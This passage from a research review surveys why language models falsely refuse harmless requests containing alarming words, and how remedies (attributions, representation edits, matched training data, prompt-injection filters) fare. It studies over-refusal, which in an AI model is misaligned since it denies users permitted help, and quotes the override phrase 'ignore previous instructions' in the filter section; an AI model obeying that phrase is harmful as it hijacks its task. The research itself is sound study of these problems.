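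Sometimes the trigger was a phrase, such as "what steps" or "without getting caught", and deleting it lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points. Deleting "without getting caught" changes the request, so a drop in that case is weaker evidence that superficial wording caused the refusal. Still, a list of single words would miss such phrases.

### How training can create a trigger word

Experiments on finished models cannot show where the models' sensitivity to words comes from, so Kim and Kim varied the training data. They took models with no chat training and trained them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals.

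A refusal usually opens with a sentence declining the request ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and then explains the danger. Kim and Kim trained some models on both parts and others on only one. In a further version, the explanation always named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, whereas in other versions it might refer only to "this kind of behavior".

The table shows the percentage of requests that the models answered. The safe requests are the 250 from XSTEST and 300 from OKTest, a similar set by Shi and colleagues. Safe requests that received partial or overly cautious answers do not count as answered. The harmful requests come from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

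| Answers to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTEST | OKTest | Harmful | Mistral-7B: XSTEST | OKTest | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 | 49 | 55 | 0 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 44 | 2 | 56 | 53 | 1 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 6 | 75 | 77 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the action | 80 | 72 | 5 | 83 | 85 | 8 |

Leaving the refusal sentence out of training made the models answer 19 to 32 points more of the safe requests, but also 4 to 6 points more of the harmful ones. On four benchmarks that include attempts to trick a model into helping, the models trained only on explanations were about as safe as those trained on both the explanation and the refusal sentence.

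Kim and Kim then tested whether a model learns to associate the refusal sentence with particular words. Their 256 harmful training requests contained five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a different keyword for each. They added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 answers to requests with the chosen keyword, and the other answers had only explanations. They tested every version on 50 safe requests per keyword. The third column below shows the average for the four versions with a different chosen keyword.

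| Keyword in the safe request | Answered, no refusal sentences in training | Answered, refusal sentence for another keyword | Answered, refusal sentence for this keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

A model answered safe requests containing a keyword less often, by an average of 11 percentage points, if that keyword had appeared with the refusal sentence in training. With 50 requests per keyword, the differences for "kill" and "money" are about three requests each and could be chance. But the differences for all five keywords were in the same direction.

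The effect can also spread from one keyword to another, as it did with "money". The share of safe "money" requests that the models answered fell from 60% to 42% no matter which other keyword had the refusal sentence, and only the last 6 points were specific to "money".

This is the most direct evidence that training can turn a word into a trigger for refusal. The researchers kept the harmful requests the same in all the versions and changed only which answers began with the refusal sentence. The result supports the explanation that Röttger and colleagues suspected but could not test.

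The wording of the refusal sentence may matter less than repeating it every time. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" instead, Llama answered only 44% of the safe XSTEST requests, almost as few as with the refusal sentence. With 15 different refusal sentences, it answered 55%. This may be because a model can learn to produce a fixed opening from a single word in the request, but needs more of the request to explain a specific danger.

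Developers train current chatbots on much larger and more varied data, so it is uncertain how many of the chatbots' remaining false refusals are caused by a word.

### Whether attributions find the trigger word

Adding and replacing words takes many runs of the model. Attributions could identify a trigger word from a single refused request, if they are accurate. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with a set of requests in which they had marked the words likely to cause a refusal. They counted how often each method picked out the marked words:

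| Method | Matches |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 82% |
| Integrated gradients | 76% |
| Ablation | 71% |

Like ablation (another name for occlusion), SHAP removes words, but it averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words. This helps when a request has two trigger words and either is enough for a refusal. Removing only one changes nothing, so ablation gives both a score of zero. SHAP also removes each word from versions that already lack the other, so it gives each word half of the effect. This may explain some of SHAP's lead, although Yuan and colleagues did not test it.

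The percentages measure agreement with human expectations, which is weaker evidence than Bastings and colleagues got by planting words, because nobody had confirmed that the marked words caused the refusals. A method that always chose the most alarming word would score well even if something else had caused the refusal. Yuan and colleagues used the SHAP results to guide several remedies, such as telling the model to ignore a word.

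An alarming word is not always the cause of a refusal. Kim and Kim inspected attributions for 79 safe XSTEST requests, based on how strongly each word affected the model's certainty about how to begin its answer. For Llama trained with refusal sentences, the attributions pointed to a risky word in 48 requests, to words with little meaning in 24, and to the words that conveyed the actual request in only 7. For Llama trained on explanations only, they pointed to the words that conveyed the request in 78. If these attributions are right, a list of alarming words would miss 31 of the 79 cases (39%) in the first model.

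Attributions can also suggest triggers that nobody has thought of. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier for each of 25 chatbots to predict which requests it would refuse. They used integrated gradients to score the words in each classifier's input, then divided each score by the word's frequency in English so that common words would not dominate. GPT-4o-mini wrote new harmless requests around the highest-scoring words. The researchers ran the chatbots on the resulting 450,000 requests to measure how many they actually refused.

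Models from the same family tended to share triggers. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to the word piece "ians", which ends the names of many groups, such as "Christians". Words related to theft or insults ranked high in several families. But the attributions explain the small classifier, which may rely on different words from the chatbot it imitates.

### Refusals that vary with the social group

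Identity terms can also trigger refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a person from a given social group would label a text. One task was to rate the text's offensiveness, another was to rate its politeness, and a third was a logic task in which the group should not matter. They combined each text with randomly chosen groups and wordings, so differences between groups should not come from the texts.

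The models refused 14.7% of the time for a Black person and 12.3% for a white person, averaged across models and tasks. The rate was about 8% for Muslims and for transgender men and women, and between 4% and 5% for women, men, atheists and able-bodied people.

The high rate for white people suggests that the models react to any mention of race, not only to mentions of groups that often face discrimination. Swapping "Black" for "white" would show a difference of only 2 points, even though prompts with either word are refused far more often than prompts with "able-bodied".

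The models may also be reacting to the meaning of the request. Asking how a Black person would rate an insult invites the model to stereotype, and some developers may want it to decline. The study counts all of these as false refusals.

Most of the refusals came from older models. When rating offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and Llama3.2-3B 0.1%. Qwen2.5-32B never refused. In the Gemma family, however, the rate rose from 0.2% for the first-generation 7B model to 13% for the second-generation 9B model. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the social group and the wording of the question.

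### The dispute over attention

Researchers disagree about how a trigger word affects the decision inside a model. Shi and colleagues blame excessive attention to harmful words. They measured the importance of a word at each layer as

importance = |Σ (attention weight × derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)|

where the sum runs over the layer's sets of attention weights. They compared sentences such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" in Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B, another small chat model. "Kill" was about equally important in safe and unsafe sentences, so they concluded that the models take a shortcut from the word to the decision. A system prompt that stressed safety made such words more important in every layer.

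Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B did not pay excess attention to harm words. At the end of the request, total attention weight was 7.17 on a harm word and 7.36 on the neutral word paired with it, a difference well within the margin of error. They then traced which parts of the model produced the shift towards refusal. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, contributed 73%, nearly all of it in the later part of the model. Attention contributed 3%, including 1% from direct attention to the harm word. The other 24% came from DeltaNet layers, which also pass information between positions and replace attention in 24 of the model's 32 blocks.

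The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. If "kill" and "fold" have the same attention weight of 0.05, but the derivative is 4 for "kill" and 1 for "fold", then the importance is 0.20 for "kill" and 0.05 for "fold". Shi and colleagues also mainly compared safe and unsafe sentences containing the same word, which cannot show that a harmful word gets more attention than a neutral one.

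The models and tasks differed too. Shi and colleagues asked older models to label sentences as safe or unsafe, which may not involve the same process as refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues studied models just before they answered, but traced the parts of only one model, and most of that model's blocks have no ordinary attention.

The 1% figure does not make attention irrelevant either, because a feed-forward layer at the end of the request cannot detect an earlier word unless another part of the model has carried information about it there. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy using the information available to attention at the word's position. Attention and DeltaNet layers probably pass this information along, partly through other words, for later feed-forward layers to turn into a push towards refusal. Blocking the connections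 from the word while a model is refusing would test this more directly.

The studies also differ on how much context matters. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, "kill" was often the word that pushed most strongly towards refusal in both safe and unsafe XSTEST requests, but the total shift towards refusal still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998. These models evidently use the rest of the sentence, and the word adds its own push, as the group word does in the invented scorer. If most of that push arises in feed-forward layers, penalizing attention weights alone would probably leave much of it in place.

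## What has been tried against false refusals inside the model

No published study appears to have trained a language model with a penalty on how much trigger words contribute to refusal. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for attribution, attention, saliency, integrated-gradients, causal, counterfactual and explanation regularization found none. The searches may have missed a study that uses another name for the method, and companies may have tried the idea without publishing it.

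Researchers have used attributions to choose training examples and to correct individual answers. They have also changed the representations of whole requests through training or while the model runs.

### The closest training methods

Penalties on listed words are still used for classifiers. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) applies one to text. It locates misleading words in the input, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings, and adds the size of that gradient to the loss. It also replaces listed words with others from the list, either at random or by searching for the replacements with the largest gradients, so that the penalty covers more than the exact wording of the training data. One of the word lists comes from film reviews, and the method does not address refusals.

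The nearest relative for refusals is a method by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, for models that reason in writing before they answer. They take harmful requests that the model refuses, mask one word at a time, and measure how much the refusal's probability changes:

score(w) = | average over the refusal's tokens of [log p(token with w masked) − log p(token in the original)] |

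This method applies occlusion to a refusal. If masking "exploit" lowers the refusal's average log-probability from −0.2 to −0.9, the word scores 0.7. The researchers keep the model's written reasoning fixed, so the score reflects only the final answer.

Squaring this score and adding it to the loss would give a penalty much like Kennedy and colleagues' occlusion penalty. Liu and colleagues instead use the score to build training data. GPT-4o writes harmless requests around the highest-scoring words, another model writes helpful answers, and the target model trains on these together with harmful requests. During reinforcement learning, refusing one of the harmless requests lowers the target model's reward. Training therefore discourages reliance on these words only through examples where relying on them gives the wrong answer.

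The method includes a consistency loss, but it targets a different shortcut. Models can learn to refuse partly because of the formatting markers around a user's message, so the loss trains the model to give the same safe answer when it cannot attend to those markers. Liu and colleagues decided against hiding words in the same way, because hiding a phrase such as "SQL injection" during training would break the request's grammar and meaning. This is a good reason not to train a model to answer the masked request as if it were complete, but a weaker reason not to use a masked copy only for comparison, as Kennedy and colleagues did with BERT.

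The full method cut false refusals by more than 58% on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. This figure combines the effects of the new data and the consistency loss.

The researchers also followed one model through reinforcement learning. Its dependence on formatting grew during the first 40 steps and then shrank, but false refusals kept rising until about step 100. The researchers attribute this to a shift from relying on formatting to relying on sensitive words. By then the reward was almost at its maximum, so ordinary training put little pressure on the model to unlearn the shortcut.

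Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, penalize the effect of swapping a word, although their subject is bias and not refusal. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and trained Qwen3-4B to answer both alike. Their most direct method, response matching, compares the probabilities of the next token under the two prompts:

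loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over positions of D(q, q′)

Here q and q′ are the two sets of probabilities, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The same loss could compare a request containing "kill" with one containing "stop".

Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests of bias. In longer answers, the two responses began alike but later diverged. This might matter less for refusals, since a model usually commits to refusing in its first few words.

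Demir and colleagues also tried three methods that compare the scores a reward model gives the responses during training. All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. One cause was the reward model, which gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. Training against false refusals could run into the same problem if the reward model also reacts to alarming words.

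### Correcting a single refused request

SHAP did best in Yuan and colleagues' test of attribution methods. They used the words it identified to change how a model handles a request, without training the model. One method, attention steering, reduced the model's attention to those words and slightly lowered some of its output scores. They also tried adding an instruction to ignore the words and having a language model rephrase the request.

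The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered.

| Model | Requests | No remedy | Attention steering | Instruction to ignore | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Safe | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 |
| | Unsafe | 39.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | Safe | 86.8 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| | Unsafe | 28.5 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe | 88.4 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
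| | Unsafe | 65.0 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | 91.6 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| | Unsafe | 68.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 |

Every remedy made every model answer more unsafe requests. Attention steering caused the largest increase. On Llama-2-13B, it raised compliance by 9.6 points on safe requests and 15.5 points on unsafe ones. One would expect this if the alarming word is also evidence of harm.

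Rephrasing did better than attention steering on both measures for all four models. It removes the alarming word but leaves the purpose of the request in the text, so the model can still judge that purpose. Some of the gain may come from rewording that makes the request milder, as many of the synonyms did in *Which Words a Model Fears*.

Yuan and colleagues also warn that a wrong attribution can make a remedy useless or harmful. These remedies take extra computing for every request, because SHAP has to run the model on many altered versions of the text. A penalty would move that extra computing to training.

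### How a loss on representations differs from a penalty on a word

Most attempts to train away false refusals act on the representation of the whole request. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) has a simple example of such a loss, though for toxic text instead of refusals. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, estimates how toxic the representation h is, and training adds this estimate to the loss:

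loss = ordinary loss + λ × p(toxic | h)

Here h is an average over all the tokens in a training batch. The loss discourages toxic representations whichever words produced them.

A loss on the representation of a request can stop a false refusal without removing the model's reliance on the trigger word. Suppose a refusal score starts at −1.0 and rises by 2.0 if a request contains "kill", and the model refuses when the score is above zero. "How do I kill a Python process?" scores 1.0, so the model refuses. The loss pushes this score down, but the model can satisfy it by learning to subtract 2.0 whenever a request contains "Python". "Kill" still adds 2.0, so the model still refuses "How do I kill a frozen app?".

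A penalty on the word "kill" can't be avoided this way, because masking the word would still change the score by 2.0. To reduce the penalty, the model has to shrink that change, which lowers the score of every request containing "kill". This fixes both safe requests, but it also lowers the score of "How do I kill my neighbour?", which the model then has to learn to refuse from the combination of words.

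A loss on representations needs no word list, so it can act on refusals caused by a phrase or a topic. It can also push harmful requests towards refusal, which helps keep the model from becoming too compliant.

Harkare and colleagues tried both approaches in a sentiment classifier, combining a penalty on attributions with a loss that makes the representation of a review similar to that of an altered copy. The penalty was essential, and they got their best results on the hardest new kinds of text without the representation loss. Sentiment classification is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse, so this is only weak evidence about how the two approaches would compare on false refusals.

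### Moving safe requests away from refusal

Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, trained models to move the representations of safe requests away from refusal. They first computed a refusal direction at one layer:

R = average representation of harmful requests − average representation of benign requests

They used 64 requests of each kind and took the representation at the last position before the answer. The part of a request's representation a that lies along this direction is its projection:

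projection = (R · a / |R|²) R

Each request then gets a training target, which is *a* − α × projection if the request is safe and *a* + α × projection if it is harmful. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current representation and its target, so it is zero when both point the same way.

Suppose R is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. A falsely refused request at (3, 4) has the target (1.5, 4). An ordinary request at (0.4, 4) has the target (0.2, 4), so it hardly moves. A harmful request at (5, 1) has the target (7.5, 1).

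The researchers made the shift proportional because requests differ in how much correction they need. For each falsely refused request, they subtracted increasing amounts of R until the model answered. The amount needed had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the projection. When they trained with the same shift for every request, the model produced nonsense.

The training data included only 100 safe requests of the kind models tend to refuse. The table shows average compliance on five sets of such requests and refusals on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

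| Model | Safe requests answered, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Safety fell only slightly by this measure, but AdvBench doesn't test requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Training changed only one layer, so it took four minutes for Llama-2-7B. Training layer 13 of 32 gave the results above, while training layer 5 or layer 25 left compliance unchanged.

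The method needs a label for each request as a whole. Its targets depend only on where the request lies along the refusal direction, so the loss does not identify which word put it there.

### Editing activations without training

Other researchers leave the weights alone and change activations while the model runs. One such method, called Surgical, computes a false-refusal vector v from examples and removes it from the model's activations:

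a′ = a − (v · a / |v|²) v

This adds almost no computation, and developers can switch it off. In Dabas and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, it raised average compliance with safe requests from 61.5% to 86.4%, while refusals on AdvBench fell only from 99.6% to 99.4%. On Gemma-7B, it raised compliance from 71.8% to 75.6%, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% to 91%.

The results depend heavily on the examples used to compute the vector. The 86.4% came from a vector based on OR-Bench. With a vector based on OKTest, average compliance was only 63.9%, barely better than with no edit. A single vector apparently captures what the falsely refused requests in one collection have in common, and that may be of little help with another collection. Anyone who uses this method has to check it on several collections.

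*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) edits attention instead. It looks for attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer) that are overly sensitive to safety cues and scales down their output. Finding the heads through a request's nouns gave the best balance, while using the verbs or the last token made safety substantially worse.

This method and attention steering both depend on attention playing a part in false refusals. Direct attention to harm words contributed very little to them in Qwen3.5-4B, so anyone who edits attention in a new model should first check that it plays a part there.

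### Separating safe requests from harmful ones

Several studies have tried to explain why training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training. Early in training, the model became more likely to refuse a request that only seemed toxic, and even an ordinary one. The paper also measured how similarly the model treats different requests when its weights change. Harmful and seemingly harmful requests remained very similar by this measure, so teaching the model to refuse one kind also taught it to refuse the other. The paper's remedy, DCR, trains the model to tell the two apart before safety training begins.

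Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights were similar across harmful requests and mostly lay along a few directions. A training step along these directions can therefore push many requests towards refusal at once, including safe ones.

Their method, GOAL, changes two things. First, it finds the ten main directions in the gradients of harmful requests and removes these directions from the gradient g of every safe but alarming request:

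g′ = g − Pg

P is the matrix that picks out the part of g along the ten directions. If the only direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). The model still learns to answer the safe request, but only through changes that do not interfere with what it learns from harmful requests. The gradients of harmful requests stay unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe.

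Second, GOAL adds a contrastive loss, which makes the representations of harmful requests less similar to those of safe but alarming ones, and the representations within each group more similar. The loss acts on the last layer, where the two groups overlapped more than in the middle of the model.

Chen and colleagues compared GOAL with earlier methods and with ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. All the methods that involve training used examples of safe requests that sound alarming. SCANS, like Surgical, edits activations while the model runs. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of safe requests answered, averaged across five sets, and "harmful" is the percentage of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench that were refused.

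| Method | Llama-2-7B: safe | Harmful | Llama-2-13B: safe | Harmful | Gemma-7B: safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 96 | 60.0 | 96 | 71.7 | 90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5 | 96 | 84.0 | 97 | 76.0 | 96 |
| SCANS | 82.2 | 94 | 77.8 | 98 | 69.6 | 89 |
| Surgical | 84.0 | 95 | 79.0 | 95 | 77.5 | 87 |
| DCR | 86.3 | 94 | 81.4 | 94 | 77.4 | 89 |
| Dabas and colleagues | 88.4 | 95 | 83.6 | 95 | 79.9 | 88 |
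| GOAL | 90.9 | 96 | 89.7 | 97 | 85.7 | 97 |

GOAL did best on safe requests for all three models without weakening refusals of harmful ones. But on the two Llama models, ordinary fine-tuning achieved about four-fifths of GOAL's improvement. On Llama-2-13B, none of the other special methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning on safe requests. Most of the benefit there seems to come from training on helpful answers to safe requests that sound alarming, and any new penalty would have to improve on that.

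On Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning gave 85.5%. Adding gradient projection alone raised this to only 87.4%, and adding the contrastive loss alone raised it to only 86.3%, but adding both raised it to 90.9%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models that already refuse few safe requests may not gain as much.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, aimed to make models resist attempts to extract harmful answers without the extra false refusals that usually follow. Their method changes the model through training, although the title may suggest that it edits activations during use.

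One loss term makes the model's representations of harmful requests and answers unlike the original ones, so that the model can no longer produce those answers in the same way. The researchers give less weight to harmful examples that resemble falsely refused requests:

weight of example i = exp(−cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ/T)

where c is the cosine similarity between the example and the average falsely refused request, and T controls how much the weights differ. A second term keeps representations of ordinary conversations and proper refusals close to the original. The researchers also put the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse with more context than the request alone.

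The table compares their method with CB, an earlier method that also alters the representations of harmful text but without these weights. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of safe requests refused.

| Model | Original | CB | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 13.7 / 40.3 | 7.5 / 45.2 | 8.6 / 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 / 13.5 | 9.3 / 37.5 | 12.2 / 21.0 |
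| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 / 15.1 | 16.9 / 15.6 | 17.1 / 14.8 |

On Llama3-8B, the method reduced both kinds of error. On Mistral-7B, it made the model much safer but raised false refusals by 7.5 points, compared with 24 points for CB. On Qwen2.5-7B, it changed little. The method is therefore better seen as a way to limit the side effects of safety training than as a fix for false refusals.

The researchers justified their method by arguing that models cannot effectively distinguish falsely refused requests from malicious ones. They trained probes on the representations of ordinary and malicious requests, and these probes mostly classified falsely refused requests as malicious. But the training data included no safe requests with alarming words, so the probes may have learned to react to the words themselves. Chen and colleagues observed a separation between falsely refused and malicious requests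 in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, so the model may contain the information needed to tell them apart even when it does not use it well in deciding whether to refuse.

### Training on safe requests that resemble the harmful ones

The main alternative to a word penalty is better training data. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) built safe requests from the harmful ones used to teach a model to refuse. They use "refusal triggers" to mean the harmless parts of a harmful request, such as "create a video" or "can you help me", rather than trigger words. A model can also come to associate these parts with refusal.

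GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model refused 71% of the rewritten requests after safety training, up from 4% before it. It refused fewer when the rewrites were less similar to the originals, down to 45% for the least similar.

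The researchers then used 248 such requests, with helpful answers, as the benign part of the safety training data. They compared this with using about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were versions that other developers had trained to refuse very little. The table averages the results of five tests with benign requests and three with harmful ones.

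| Model and training | Benign data | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Before training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| | Alpaca | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| | Matched requests | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Before training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| | Alpaca | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| | Matched requests | 28.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Before training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
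| | Alpaca | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| | Matched requests | 16.2% | 13.3% |

Training with the matched requests prevented most of the false refusals that remained with Alpaca, using about one-ninetieth as many examples. It also led to a few more answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning, and about ten percentage points more after reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning results, refusals did not fall below the original level on any benign test, although Xue and colleagues write that their data brings them below it.

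The comparison also overstates the method's benefit, because the Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of primary-school mathematics problems, which no developer would accept in a product. Even with the matched data, the two fine-tuned models refused more than half of the requests in OR-Bench's hard set. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* similarly found that replacing some Alpaca examples with requests from OR-Bench did not solve over-refusal in Qwen-7B.

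Xue and colleagues remove the alarming part of a request and keep the harmless part. The resulting data should help with false refusals triggered by phrases like "can you help me". Liu and colleagues keep the alarming words but change the purpose of the request, which should help with words like "exploit". A penalty on a list of alarming words would compete mainly with Liu and colleagues' approach.

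Changing the answers in the training data can also help. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version, each refusal followed a short written reflection on the request. Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the safe XSTEST requests when trained on reflections written by GPT-4, compared with 64% when trained without reflections. It still answered none of the unsafe XSTEST requests and 1% of the MaliciousInstruct requests. When trained on its own reflections, it answered 3% of the MaliciousInstruct requests.

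Si and colleagues also computed attributions for a handful of requests and found that the models trained with reflections relied less on sensitive words. They never penalized those attributions. Their result is consistent with Kim and Kim's finding that models trained on explanations alone responded more to a request's meaning than to its risky words.

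## How a word-level penalty on refusals could be built and tested

A penalty on trigger words would be easiest to try on prompt filters, the small classifiers that many developers use to check text before a chatbot's language model receives it. Many of these filters check for prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model abandon its original instructions. A typical attack begins "ignore previous instructions", so "ignore" easily becomes a trigger word. Like a hate speech classifier, a filter returns one score, so the same losses would work with a new word list.

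### False alarms in prompt filters

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure how filters react to such words. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise discarded the words that had no real link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

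The table shows the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own filter.

| Filter | NotInject (harmless) | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| InjecGuard | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

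The first three filters flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so their NotInject results are weak evidence about trigger words. ProtectAI's results are more informative because its filter flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word but 54% of those with three.

Removing the words is a better test of whether they cause the false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with the 113 prompts that have three trigger words:

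| Filter | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for more than half of the false alarms from ProtectAI's filter and most of those from Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2. They account for almost none of Deepset's, so a word penalty would hardly help that filter. In Li and Liu's earlier test, Lakera Guard flagged only about 20% of the same prompts, but it is a commercial service and its developer may have changed it since then.

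Newer filters for general unsafe content do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But a low rate of flagging harmless prompts is useful only if the filter also catches attacks. In Li and Liu's test, LlamaGuard3 flagged one of the 339 harmless prompts but caught only 28% of the attacks.

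### What adding harmless examples achieved

Li and Liu's remedy was to add training data. They trained a filter, then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the filter flagged was a trigger. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using these tokens, and retrained the filter from scratch with those prompts added.

They compared this with a method from *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) that automatically finds misleading words and masks them, much like word removal.

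| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Masking | 13.3% | 65.5% |
| 500 added prompts | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 added prompts | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 added prompts | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Masking made the filter miss more attacks, just as removing words made hate speech classifiers miss more hate speech. Adding 1,000 prompts reduced false alarms about as much without increasing missed attacks, though adding 2,000 did increase them. Retraining the filter also helped, since a finished filter that was only trained further with the new prompts still flagged 31.9% of NotInject prompts.

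These results are probably too favorable. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the test sets themselves. GPT-4o-mini also generated both the added prompts and NotInject from the same instructions, so the filter was trained on prompts that resembled the test prompts.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) expanded the training data of two filters with harmless prompts that look like attacks. This nearly ended false alarms on test prompts that researchers had written for the purpose, but not on security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. A prompt's structure affected false alarms most, and its source had a smaller, separate effect.

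Li and Liu's filter, later renamed and published as *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had a similar problem outside NotInject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model uses tools such as email and online banking. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless texts that the tools returned, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. One flagged text confirmed that a password had been updated. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0% and 0.6%.

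Liu attributes such differences to the form of the training inputs. The best filter on AgentDojo had been trained on text from similar tools. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 82% of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless texts. A word penalty cannot fix errors caused by an unfamiliar format, so it should be tested on filters whose false alarms fall when the trigger words are removed.

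Li and Liu mention Liu and Avci's work as one way to reduce shortcuts, but they did not test its penalty. Since they published their data and code, another researcher could add a SOC penalty to the same filter and compare it with masking and with the added prompts. The filter should give little weight to "ignore" by itself but still give a lot to "ignore previous instructions". SOC is the attribution method best suited to preserving such combinations.

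### Choosing a refusal score

A chatbot needs a different version of the penalty because it returns text instead of a score. The version proposed here appears to be untested, and the numbers in its worked example are invented.

Training requires a refusal score that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge sampled answers, which is a good final test, but the resulting count of refusals has no gradient.

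In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored each request by the log-probability that the answer begins with "I can't". They compared these scores with judged answers from Llama-3.2-3B to 11,000 requests. About 88% of the refusals began this way, but the score had an AUC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample, which means that a refused request scored higher than an answered one about three times in four.

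A better score would add up the probabilities of many openings, collected from the model's own refusals. Let P be that total, and define the refusal score as

s = log(P / (1 − P))

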